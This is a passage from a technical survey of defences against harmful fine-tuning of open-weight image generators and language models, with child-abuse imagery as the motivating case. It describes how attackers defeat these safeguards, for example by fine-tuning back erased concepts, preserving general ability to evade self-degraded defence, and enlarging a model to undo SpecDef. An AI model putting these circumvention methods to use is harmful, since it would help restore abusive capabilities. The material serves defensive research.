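A defender who has no harmful images can still name the harm, list prompts that ask for it, and choose harmless responses to those prompts. Several methods train on this material. Some of them also generate harmful data during training, and others use it at one step, although developers of these methods often say that none is needed.

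### Erasing a concept by name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a concept-erasure method that needs only a short description of the concept, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity".

A name is enough because the model already knows what it refers to. Text-to-image models can predict noise with or without a caption, and the difference between the two predictions shows which way the caption pulls the picture. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to pull the opposite way. Given a noisy picture x at step t and a concept c, the second copy learns to predict

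ε₀(x, t) − η [ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

where ε₀ is the frozen model's prediction and η sets the strength of the push. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen model predicts 0.3 without the caption and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.1. After 1,000 such training steps, a prompt that names the concept steers the picture away from it.

ESD generates the noisy pictures itself. At each step, the copy in training starts from random noise and partly draws the concept. Gandikota and colleagues therefore collect no data, but a defender who used ESD against CSAM would be making a model partly generate abuse images. The formula can be applied to any noisy picture, so the defender could try starting from harmless ones instead. The erasure would probably be weaker, because the model would never be trained on the pictures it is supposed to avoid.

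The choice of which weights to change also matters. The cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the picture, and changing only these (ESD-x) mostly affects prompts that name the concept. The other layers help draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues found that changing those layers (ESD-u) worked better for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

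### Editing the weights without generating pictures

Closed-form editing calculates the new weights directly, with no training steps. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a vector, and matrices in the cross-attention layers turn that vector into outputs that guide the image. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces UCE, which changes these matrices so that the name of an unwanted concept produces the same outputs as a harmless substitute. For example, "Van Gogh" might produce the same outputs as "art".

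In the notation of *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparser version, cᵢ is the vector for a concept to erase, cᵢ* the vector for its substitute, and cⱼ the vector for a concept to keep. With W₀ as the original matrix, the new matrix W minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The first sum redirects the unwanted names, the second protects the others, and the last term keeps W close to the original. Because the whole expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one calculation:

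W = W₀ (Σᵢ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λI) (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹

UCE uses only words and never runs the image generator, so a defender could apply it to CSAM without producing even part of a picture. But the defender couldn't then prompt the model to check whether the edit had worked. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test such models on substitute concepts or avoid testing them.

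A concept's name also covers only part of the concept. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that ESD uses the single word "nudity" for the whole concept, although words as unrelated as "birth" can produce explicit content. The method in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to address this by deriving new vectors from the edited model, erasing those too, and repeating the cycle three times. But every closed-form edit of this kind changes only the cross-attention layers, and much of the model's ability to draw the concept is in the other layers.

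### Why an erased concept comes back

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Such a user has no separate filter to delete, but can still undo the erasure by fine-tuning the model. In the notation used earlier, H(θₚ, T) is the quality of the harmful output after T steps of fine-tuning. Erasure makes H(θₚ, 0) low, but resilience requires H(θₚ, T) to stay low for every T up to the attacker's budget, and the objectives of ESD and UCE do not address any T above zero.

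*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested both methods with light fine-tuning and found that the erased objects returned in high visual quality. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated images could also bring erased concepts back, so an attacker may not need pictures of the concept, and an ordinary user might undo a safeguard by accident.

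Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured this by erasing guns from Stable Diffusion and then teaching the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. They tested the model before and after this fine-tuning, with prompts an algorithm had optimised to get round the erasure. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a gun. DreamBooth and LoRA are two ways of fine-tuning.

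| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 51% | 60% |
| UCE | 36% | 48% | 42% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% | 36% |
| SHACE | 10% | 16% | 18% |

SHACE, the paper's own method, identifies attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that hardly change when people fine-tune the model on unrelated data. It leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes the erasure in the rest. The idea is that fine-tuning tends to restore the stable heads to their original behaviour, so an erasure that relies on them won't last.

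The results support protecting some heads, but they give little support to this explanation of why it helps. With no heads protected, the basic rate of gun images rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. With the 30 most stable heads protected, it rose to 6%, and with 30 random heads protected, it rose from 2% to 4%. On the optimised prompts, the rate rose by 6 points with the stable heads and 8 with the random ones. Choosing stable heads over random ones made the initial erasure more thorough but made little difference to how well it lasted.

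SHACE also needs more than a text description of the concept, because it trains on finished images of the concept that the original model generates. Li, Xiong and colleagues state that neither SHACE nor other methods of this type can guarantee that an attacker won't retrain the model on the erased concept, which is the main attack for CSAM. Erasure can still be a useful first step, as it was for IMMA.

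### Vaccine

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), the language-model defence that preceded Booster, trains only on harmful prompts with safe answers. It is based on the observation that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on data that includes harmful examples shifts the model's internal representations of the original safety prompts. More harmful examples shift them further, and the model starts to forget its safe answers.

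Vaccine prepares for this by shifting the representations on purpose during safety training. It solves

minimise over w: maximise over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w, ε), yᵢ)

Here w is the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful prompt and yᵢ its safe answer. The vector ε contains a shift for the output of every layer, and ρ limits their combined size. The inner problem finds the shifts that most damage the safe answers, and the outer problem trains the weights to give those answers anyway. The best shift is approximately

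ε_l = ρ ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖

where ∇_l L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, and ∇L combines the gradients for all layers. Each training step therefore needs two passes through the model, one to find the shifts and one to train against them, and takes about twice as long as usual.

In the main test, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was safety-trained and then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a harmless task mixed with harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

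| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine's advantage was 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful and 3.4 points when 20% was. Huang, Hu and Liu are less concerned about high shares of harmful data because a company that fine-tunes models for customers would probably notice them, but nobody screens the data of someone who has downloaded the weights. The Vaccine model also already gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

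### Methods that build on Vaccine

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts only selected layers, which saves memory. Later work has mostly combined Vaccine with other defences or improved the safety examples, and both changes tend to reintroduce harmful data.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine with Booster in a method called VaccineBooster. Each update takes the gradient from Vaccine's shifted safety training and adds Booster's correction for a simulated step of harmful training. They used 5,000 safe examples and 1,000 harmful ones, then attacked the model with 500 harmful examples.

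| Defence | Harmful content score after the attack (lower is safer) | Requests refused after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |

The hybrid seems to produce less harmful content but also to refuse less often, though the test used only ten prompts and one run per method. When the researchers repeated the VaccineBooster run with the same settings, the refusal rate was 40% instead of 20%. They also didn't test an undefended model, so the figures don't show how much any of the three defences helped.

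The number and choice of safety examples also affect how well a defence works. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found that with Targeted Vaccine, 64.3% of answers were unsafe with 1,000 safety examples and 51.3% with 5,000. Their method learns a weight for each safe example. It trains a model briefly on the weighted examples, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, and raises the weights of the examples that best preserve safe behaviour after that step. Ordinary safety training on the selected examples lowered the percentage of unsafe answers by 3.54 points on average compared with training on a random selection. Compared with training on every example, the improvement was only 0.5 points, but training was about two and a half times as fast.

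The final training in Pharmacist uses only safe answers, but selecting them requires a harmful dataset. If that dataset is restricted, an authorised body could run the selection and return a list of safe examples, which would contain nothing illegal. This is hard to justify, though, because selection gives only a small gain over using all the examples.

### Self-degraded defence

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces self-degraded defence, which is intended to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. The defence teaches a language model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with violence might get instructions for making coffee.

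They built about 8,000 such pairs, covering 14 kinds of harm, by matching harmful prompts at random with answers from public datasets. A program compared the meaning of each prompt and answer and replaced any answer too closely related to its prompt. The defender then fine-tunes the model on the pairs in the ordinary way. SDD therefore needs harmful prompts, but no harmful answers or simulated attack.

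Chen and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to make a harmful answer y_h beat the model's original answer y₀ to the same prompt x, so the attacker maximises

exp r(x, y_h) / [exp r(x, y_h) + exp r(x, y₀)]

where r scores an answer. Training towards y_h makes y₀ less likely. Since y₀ is now a well-written, useful answer, they argue that the attacker also weakens the model's general ability to write such answers. Their theorem shows that this can happen under certain conditions, not that it must.

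In tests of SDD, fine-tuning on harmful examples did damage the protected Llama 2 chat model, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. After harmless fine-tuning it scored 49.1%. An attack with 100 harmful examples raised the unprotected model's harmfulness rate to 80% and left the SDD model's at 0%. This rate counts only answers with the highest possible harm score, so the SDD model may still have given some harmful answers. On the Llama 2 base model, which had no earlier safety training, the rate after the same attack was 18.1% with SDD and 43.3% without it.

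An attacker could try to get round SDD by preserving the model's general ability during the attack, for instance by mixing in ordinary questions and answers. This might well work, because harmless fine-tuning doesn't trigger the damage. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for attack settings that kept at least 90% of a model's general score. With these settings, two newer models had nearly the same average harmfulness with SDD as without it (within 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the attacks had evidently made the models harmful while preserving most of their general ability.

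### What "no harmful data" means

Akram and colleagues say that VaccineBooster works without access to the user's fine-tuning data, meaning that the defender doesn't see the attacker's dataset. The method still trains on the defender's own set of harmful answers. Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD uses "no additional data", meaning that it collects none, but it does generate some. Only the last column of this table matters for a defender who isn't allowed to hold or generate the harmful material.

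| Method | Words and safe examples | Harmful answers or images |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Name of the concept | Partly generated images of it |
| UCE | Names of concepts to erase, substitute and keep | None |
| SHACE | Several prompts for the concept | Generated images of it |
| Vaccine | Harmful prompts with safe answers | None |
| SDD | Harmful prompts with unrelated answers | None |
| VaccineBooster | Harmful prompts with safe answers | 1,000 harmful answers |
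| Pharmacist | Harmful prompts with safe answers | A harmful dataset, for the selection |

UCE, Vaccine and SDD are the only three defences that a developer could adapt to CSAM without holding or generating any. For an image generator, Vaccine's or SDD's training pairs would become captions that ask for abuse images, matched with harmless pictures.

### Unlearning for fine-tuning that nobody foresaw

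Some unlearning methods try to withstand kinds of fine-tuning that the defender didn't simulate. A flatness-based method looks for weights surrounded by other weights that have also lost the concept:

minimise over θ: maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ: L_forget(θ + δ) + L_keep(θ)

L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the concept, and L_keep is low when it still does everything else well. If the method succeeds, any change to the weights smaller than ρ leaves the concept forgotten, whatever data caused the change. Vaccine notes that its structure is similar, but it shifts the representations instead of the weights.

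An invariance-based method tries to make forgetting hold across several kinds of later training. One way is to add a penalty to the forgetting loss:

L_forget(θ) + λ Σₑ ‖∇Lₑ(θ)‖²

Each Lₑ is the loss on a different harmless fine-tuning task. Making its gradient small means that training on that task will at first hardly change the weights, and the hope is that the same holds for similar tasks. The penalty does not directly limit the gradient on the harmful material, so there is less reason to expect it to protect against training on that material.

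Both approaches need a way to calculate L_forget. For text, developers usually calculate it from examples of what the model should forget. An image developer could use ESD's loss, which needs only the name of the concept to be forgotten, but would then face the same problem of partly generated images.

ResAlign, one of the erasure methods in the gun experiment, approximates fine-tuning as a search for better weights close to the released ones, and trains across many fine-tuning configurations. SHACE uses three kinds of fine-tuning to select stable heads, and relies on those heads to protect against other kinds. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested both methods against BOFT and LoHa, two kinds of fine-tuning that SHACE hadn't used to select its heads. On the optimised prompts, SHACE's rate of gun images rose from 10% to 20% with BOFT and 18% with LoHa, while ResAlign's rose from 36% to 48% with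 both. SHACE's protection therefore carried over fairly well to new algorithms, but all these tests fine-tuned the model on harmless material.

### General disturbances and directed attacks

Whether robustness to a general disturbance protects against a deliberate attack depends on the kind of disturbance. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because, in a space with d dimensions, a random shift of length r typically moves the weights only about r/√d in any given direction. For a model with a million weights, that is a thousandth of the shift's length, whereas an attacker can put the whole shift into the most damaging direction.

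Huang, Hu and Liu found that Vaccine gave more protection and did less damage to the model's usefulness when shifts were chosen from the gradient rather than at random. With shifts chosen from the gradient, 49.0% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning and accuracy on the harmless task was 93.6%. With random shifts, the figures were 56.0% and 73.8%.

Robustness to the worst possible shift in the weights protects against a directed attack only while the shift is no larger than a limit, ρ. Suppose a flatness-based method sets ρ to 0.5, and each step of fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01. An attacker who keeps moving them in one direction leaves the protected region after 50 steps. A larger ρ would help, but would make it harder to find weights that still work well. In practice, these methods usually estimate the worst shift from a single gradient, so they may fail to protect against some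 shifts smaller than ρ.

Resistance to harmless fine-tuning is even weaker evidence that a defence would resist harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called CRL, which reshapes a model's internal representations. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 in both cases. SHACE's results with pictures of dogs, people and vases should therefore not count as evidence that it would resist training on CSAM.

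### From refusals to pictures

Vaccine, SDD and their successors are also limited for child safety because their developers tested them on language models. Most of these tests measure whether a model still declines harmful requests. Fine-tuning can easily undo refusals, often with only 10 to 100 harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues distinguish safeguards based on refusal from those that aim to leave a model without harmful knowledge, and they tested only the first kind.

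An ordinary image generator turns a caption into a picture without first deciding whether to answer, so a defence trained on captions mainly changes which pictures those captions produce. An attacker can get round it simply by attaching the harmful pictures to a made-up word that the defender never used. DreamBooth already teaches models new subjects in much this way, and nothing in Vaccine's or SDD's training pairs would prepare a model for that word.

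The attacker's examples also teach an image generator more than they teach a language model. A hundred harmful answers may be enough to make a language model stop refusing, but they teach it only a little about chemistry or biology. Photographs of abuse show an image generator what to draw, so they can teach it a capability it never had as well as restore one it lost. Even a defence that preserves refusals perfectly could therefore give no protection against this kind of training.

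SDD comes closest to addressing capability, because it aims to make the attacked model useless. If it worked in an image generator, fine-tuning on CSAM would ruin the model's pictures in general, and the defender would need only captions and harmless images. But the argument for SDD is about competing answers to a prompt, and it isn't clear that teaching a generator new pictures for one caption would damage its pictures for every other caption. A developer could test this lawfully by training a model on captions about churches paired with unrelated pictures, fine-tuning it on pictures of real churches, and checking whether it can still draw anything else.

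## Slowing all fine-tuning without any data about the harm

Self-degraded defence, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model, still requires a list of harmful prompts. A defender could instead make fine-tuning on any data slow or ruinous to the model. This would require neither harmful data nor a simulated attack. If it worked, the first premise of the argument that the defender cannot succeed would be false.

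### Curvature and the size of a training step

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a model with one weight θ and the loss ½Lθ², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lθ, so a gradient step with learning rate η gives

θ_new = (1 − ηL) θ

If η = 1/L, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If η is between 1/L and 2/L, the weight overshoots but gets closer with each step. If η is above 2/L, it moves further away with each step, so the loss grows and training diverges. The higher the curvature L, the smaller the learning rate η must be for training to converge.

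A real model's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its largest singular value, σ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction, so the most sharply curved direction limits the step size, and progress along flatter directions is slow.

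*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from two standard results about how many steps training takes. Both depend on d, the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and L, an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent brings the gradient below a size ε within about (Ld/ε)² steps. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients brings the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2Ld²/ε) steps. Making L 100 times larger multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by 10. Both results are worst-case guarantees, so training can be slow when L is large, but it won't necessarily be.

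They focused on curvature because the two other ways they considered to slow an attacker looked impractical. A defender could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find. A defender could also move the weights further from the harmful solution, but a pretrained model already starts close to the solution of most tasks.

### Slowing one task

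Condition-number immunization applies this idea to a single harmful task. The condition number κ is the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest, σ_max/σ_min. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, the weights w_t after t steps satisfy

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w* is the solution. With κ = 10, this guarantees that the squared distance falls to 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. With κ = 1,000, the guarantee takes about 4,600 steps.

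Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, studied an attacker who keeps the released network fixed and trains a simple classifier on its features. They call a model immunized if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task, don't make it larger for the original task, and preserve performance on the original task. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a matrix θ, and the Hessian of the harmful task is

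H = θᵀ K θ, with K = XᵀX

where each row of X is one harmful input. The labels don't appear, so the defender needs the harmful images but not the answers that the attacker would train on.

The method adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. With σ for the singular values of the relevant Hessian, they are

R_ill = 2 / (mean of σ² − σ_min²), for the harmful task

R_well = ½ (σ_max² − mean of σ²), for the original task

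Lowering R_ill spreads the singular values apart, while lowering R_well draws them together. Zheng and colleagues prove that when either term is used alone with small enough steps, every step moves κ in the intended direction, but they have no such guarantee for the two together. If the harmful and harmless inputs vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no θ can slow one task and speed up the other.

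In a small test with house prices, predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful task and predicting the plot size for the harmless one. Immunization multiplied κ by about 19 for the sale price and divided it by about 19 for the plot size. Zheng and colleagues then tested immunization on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with recognising car models as the harmful task. On ResNet18, an older and smaller network, κ rose 2.4-fold for cars, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold for cars, and accuracy on ImageNet increased slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%. The theory covers only linear networks, and these tests don't cover an attacker who retrains the whole network. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method, it often lost much of its protection if the attacker altered the images or the defender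 used generated images.

For CSAM, the obstacle is that someone has to compute the matrix K from the images. But in the image tests, Zheng and colleagues changed only the last part of each network, so a hotline could in principle run the restricted images through the unchanged part once and hand over the resulting features. RepNoise would require constant recomputation. The legal status of such features is unsettled.

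### Plateaus

A large condition number does not guarantee slow learning, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. The inequality above gives only an upper bound on the weights' remaining distance from the solution, so actual training may be much faster.

For example, the loss ½(x² + 0.001y²) has a condition number of 1,000. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 1 with a learning rate of 1, the first step takes x to 0 and barely changes y, yet the loss drops from about 0.5 to 0.0005. The weights are still far from the solution, but that would matter little to an attacker because the loss is already low.

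Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. This bound is high when κ is large and the gradients during fine-tuning are small. A defender should therefore also put the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of a neural network.

Their method, BECON, minimises

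L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ g_min² − λ₃ g_max²

L_align trains the model to give safe answers to harmful prompts. L_plateau measures how much one small step of harmful training would reduce the harmful loss, similar to the corresponding term in Booster. To estimate curvature with little compute, BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes a gradient for each group. It uses the smallest and largest gradient lengths, g_min and g_max, as proxies for the flattest and steepest directions.

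The plateau term accounted for most of the protection. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, a Llama 2 model with ordinary safety training gave unsafe answers to 23.9% of harmful requests. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

Attackers who downloaded the weights and trained only on harmful examples did much better. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after different numbers of passes through the attack data.

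| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

BECON was the strongest defence against the short attack and RepNoise against the middle one, but none of the three did much against the longest. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON also lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%. For CSAM, it has the same drawback as Booster, because every loss term except L_align depends on harmful answers.

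### A model with four weights

A defender can slow fine-tuning on every task by making just one direction extremely steep, without knowing which directions matter for the harm.

One example is a model with two outputs, ab and cd, where all four weights equal 1. The loss is half the sum of the two outputs' squared errors. Near the solution, the curvature is a² + b² = 2 for the first pair of weights and c² + d² = 2 for the second, so the largest stable step for each pair is 2/2 = 1.

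If a is changed to 100 and b to 0.01, the first output is still 1, and nobody who only uses the model could notice a difference. But the curvature of that pair is now about 10,000, so the largest stable step is 2/10,000 = 0.0002.

Suppose someone wants to fine-tune the second output from 1 to 1.1. Before the change, a single step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes it to 1.1025. After the change, that learning rate is no longer safe. If the first output is just 0.01 too high, the gradient for b is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so b falls by 0.5 and the first output drops from 1 to about −49. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the first step takes the second output only to 1.00004, and closing nine tenths of the gap takes about 5,400 steps. The defender didn't change c or d, and didn't need to know what anyone would want to teach the second output.

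### SpecDef

Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, does the same to the matrices of a real network. Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues apply it once, just before release:

1. Choose some of the network's layers, for example five at random.
2. Split each chosen weight matrix into W = UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches its input in different directions.
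3. Multiply the largest few singular values by a big number α, such as 10,000. This gives W′ = UTΣVᵀ, where T is diagonal, with α in the chosen places and 1 in the rest.
4. Insert an extra layer C = UT⁻¹Uᵀ straight after W′, to shrink the stretched directions again.

Multiplying the two layers gives CW′ = UT⁻¹UᵀUTΣVᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. In the example with four weights, the 100 corresponds to W′ and the 0.01 to C.

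The main theorem links the stretched matrix to the curvature. Some blocks of the Hessian describe how changes in one layer interact with changes in another, and each such block contains the weights that lie between the two layers. If a block equals the product PW′Q, then

σ_max(H) ≥ σ_r(P) · σ_max(W′) · σ_s(Q) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

P and Q depend on the data and the rest of the network, and σ_r and σ_s can be any of their singular values. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how far the main directions of the three matrices are out of line. The model's steepest curvature is therefore at least the stretch of this one matrix multiplied by factors that α doesn't control. If those factors aren't zero, the defender can push the curvature above any chosen level by raising α. If the directions are at right angles, a cosine is zero and the bound is useless, which is one reason to stretch several directions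 in several layers.

A second theorem shows that SpecDef raises curvature above the chosen level without changing the model's outputs. Neither theorem involves harmful data. In practice, models stop learning below some learning rate because the updates are too small to have any effect. The defender raises α until training diverges at every learning rate above that point.

SpecDef is also fast, taking under 15 seconds to change ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Even with α set to a billion, a smaller model's scores on standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point. But because SpecDef preserves the model's outputs, it also preserves any harmful ability the model already has. The defender therefore has to remove that ability by some other means first, then use SpecDef to stop it from coming back.

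### Relearning hazardous biology

Rosati and colleagues tested this on language models that had unlearned hazardous biology. They attacked each model by retraining it on about 1,000 of the biology questions in WMDP, the expert-built proxy, and measured its score on 255 others. Each run ended when the score passed 60%, when the model's general ability to predict text collapsed, or after 510 steps. They repeated the attack at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps at the lowest and highest rates, with the final score in brackets.

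| Model | Score before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 steps (60.7%) | 10 steps (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 30 (61.8%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
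| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | Collapsed by step 10 (19.5%) | Collapsed by step 10 (19.5%) |

Only some of the earlier methods, including TAR, claim to resist retraining. TAR appears to work very well at the lowest learning rate, where 510 steps barely raised its score, but at the highest rate it lasted 66 steps. Among the earlier defences, a model whose developers had filtered its training data lasted longest, at 126 steps, though it started from a different base model.

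With SpecDef, the model collapsed in every run at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues count this as success, since an attacker wants a working model. The result depends on a large multiplier, α. With α at 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, some runs did not collapse, and the average final score was 42.4%. The budget of 510 steps is also small for a determined attacker.

The researchers used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, so their result doesn't depend on using a single learning rate as in the four-weight example. They also tried three algorithms designed to cope with uneven curvature, all of which failed against large multipliers, though small multipliers sometimes made training faster.

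Rosati and colleagues think the earlier defences create flat regions in the harmful loss, where a slow attacker gets stuck. The defences don't seem to work by raising curvature, since their weight matrices stretched inputs about as much as the original model's did. When the researchers made the curvature slightly steeper, the RepNoise model, which had resisted the attack for 510 steps, reached the target score in 26. BECON may have the same weakness, because it deliberately creates flat regions, and its main experiments don't include such an attack.

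### Image generators

Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on Stable Diffusion against LoRA, the combination that matters most for child safety. They started with a version of the model from which ESD had erased nudity. After a LoRA attack, their detector found nudity in an average of 119 generated images without further protection, 62 with IMMA, and none with SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000 on every layer that connects the prompt to the picture. Changing only one of those layers gave almost no protection.

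In a second test, the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style. By one measure, the similarity gap ratio was 44% for SpecDef and 7% for IMMA. But SpecDef's protection disappeared when the attacker used a much lower learning rate, and its ratio fell to −8%. With α at a billion, the ratio stayed at 77% at all five learning rates tested, and every picture came out black. A defender who chose α after testing only the usual learning rate would have released a model with no protection against the lower one.

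### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues also prove that this protection has a limit. Let M be the largest singular value among the network's weight matrices after the defence. For any whole number k, an attacker who knows what the defender did can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times as large, without changing its outputs. If M is a million, a model twice the size brings it down to 1,000, and one three times the size brings it down to 100. Once the value is low enough, training is fast again.

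The defender can respond by raising M, but this helps little because squaring M, say from a million to a trillion, only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs. The defender also can't raise M indefinitely, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to nearly every layer of a small language model with 360 million parameters, which more than doubled the model's size. Undoing the defence then increased the size by a further factor of about 4 for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 for a million and 10 for ten million. With the ten-million multiplier, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many gaming graphics cards have that much memory, but the same increase would be a much bigger obstacle for a model that already fills an attacker's hardware.

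Another theorem extends this limitation to defences other than SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the other parts of the network can't amplify signals or their derivatives very much, which is true of most modern designs. Under these conditions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature must therefore raise it through the weight matrices, and the same attack applies.

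Rosati and colleagues conclude that every method that tries to maximise harmful training time is open to this attack, which is broader than what they prove. The conclusion also depends on their argument that bad minima and distance are not practical alternatives, but their table suggests that filtering training data adds some distance. The theorem doesn't cover a model that never learned the harmful ability, or restrictions built into the hardware.

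They recommend the method for preventing accidents, such as an ordinary user removing a safeguard unintentionally, and not for stopping determined attackers. For CSAM, determined attackers matter more. Most offenders couldn't carry out the attack themselves, but one skilled person could restore a model and share the copy, which everyone else could then fine-tune with the usual tools.

### The cost to harmless users

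SpecDef fails the third requirement for fine-tuning resilience even before anyone attacks it, because an illustrator who fine-tuned the protected model would get the same black pictures as an offender. The illustrator could undo the defence, but people will soon stop using a protection that every legitimate user has to remove. The extra layers also make the model larger and slower for people who never fine-tune it.

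A developer could keep the original weights and fine-tune them for customers, checking what each customer uploads, but this would give up much of the benefit of an open model.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could slow fine-tuning only on certain kinds of data, by stretching the directions those data use most. But finding those directions for a harmful task requires examples of the task, or at least their features, which condition-number immunization also needs. Every curvature-based method that spares harmless tasks uses harmful data, so the one that needs no data slows harmless fine-tuning too.

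### Confining a model to an authorised domain

A defender could avoid this by specifying what the model may do instead of what it may not. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for image classifiers, mainly to stop customers from using a commercial model on data they hadn't paid for. In the source-only version, the developer has examples only from the authorised domain, the one kind of data the model is allowed to work on.

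The developer first trains a generator to imitate the authorised pictures. The method then pushes the generator away from them by several set distances and in several directions, while keeping its pictures recognisable. These altered pictures stand in for everything outside the authorised domain. The classifier then minimises

L_auth − min(b, a · L_other · D)

L_auth is the network's error on authorised pictures, and L_other is its error on the altered ones. D measures how far apart the two groups lie in the network's internal features, up to a cap. The numbers a and b keep the second term from dominating. Without D, the network might learn only to give wrong answers at the last layer, which a little fine-tuning on forbidden data would correct.

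Wang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of digits, including handwriting, house numbers and computer-made images. A classifier trained on one set of handwritten digits kept its 98.9% accuracy on that set. Its accuracy on digits scanned from envelopes fell from 86.4% to 13.8%; guessing would give 10%. The weakest result was for a model trained on computer-made digits, whose accuracy on the handwritten ones fell from 60.4% to 39.2%.

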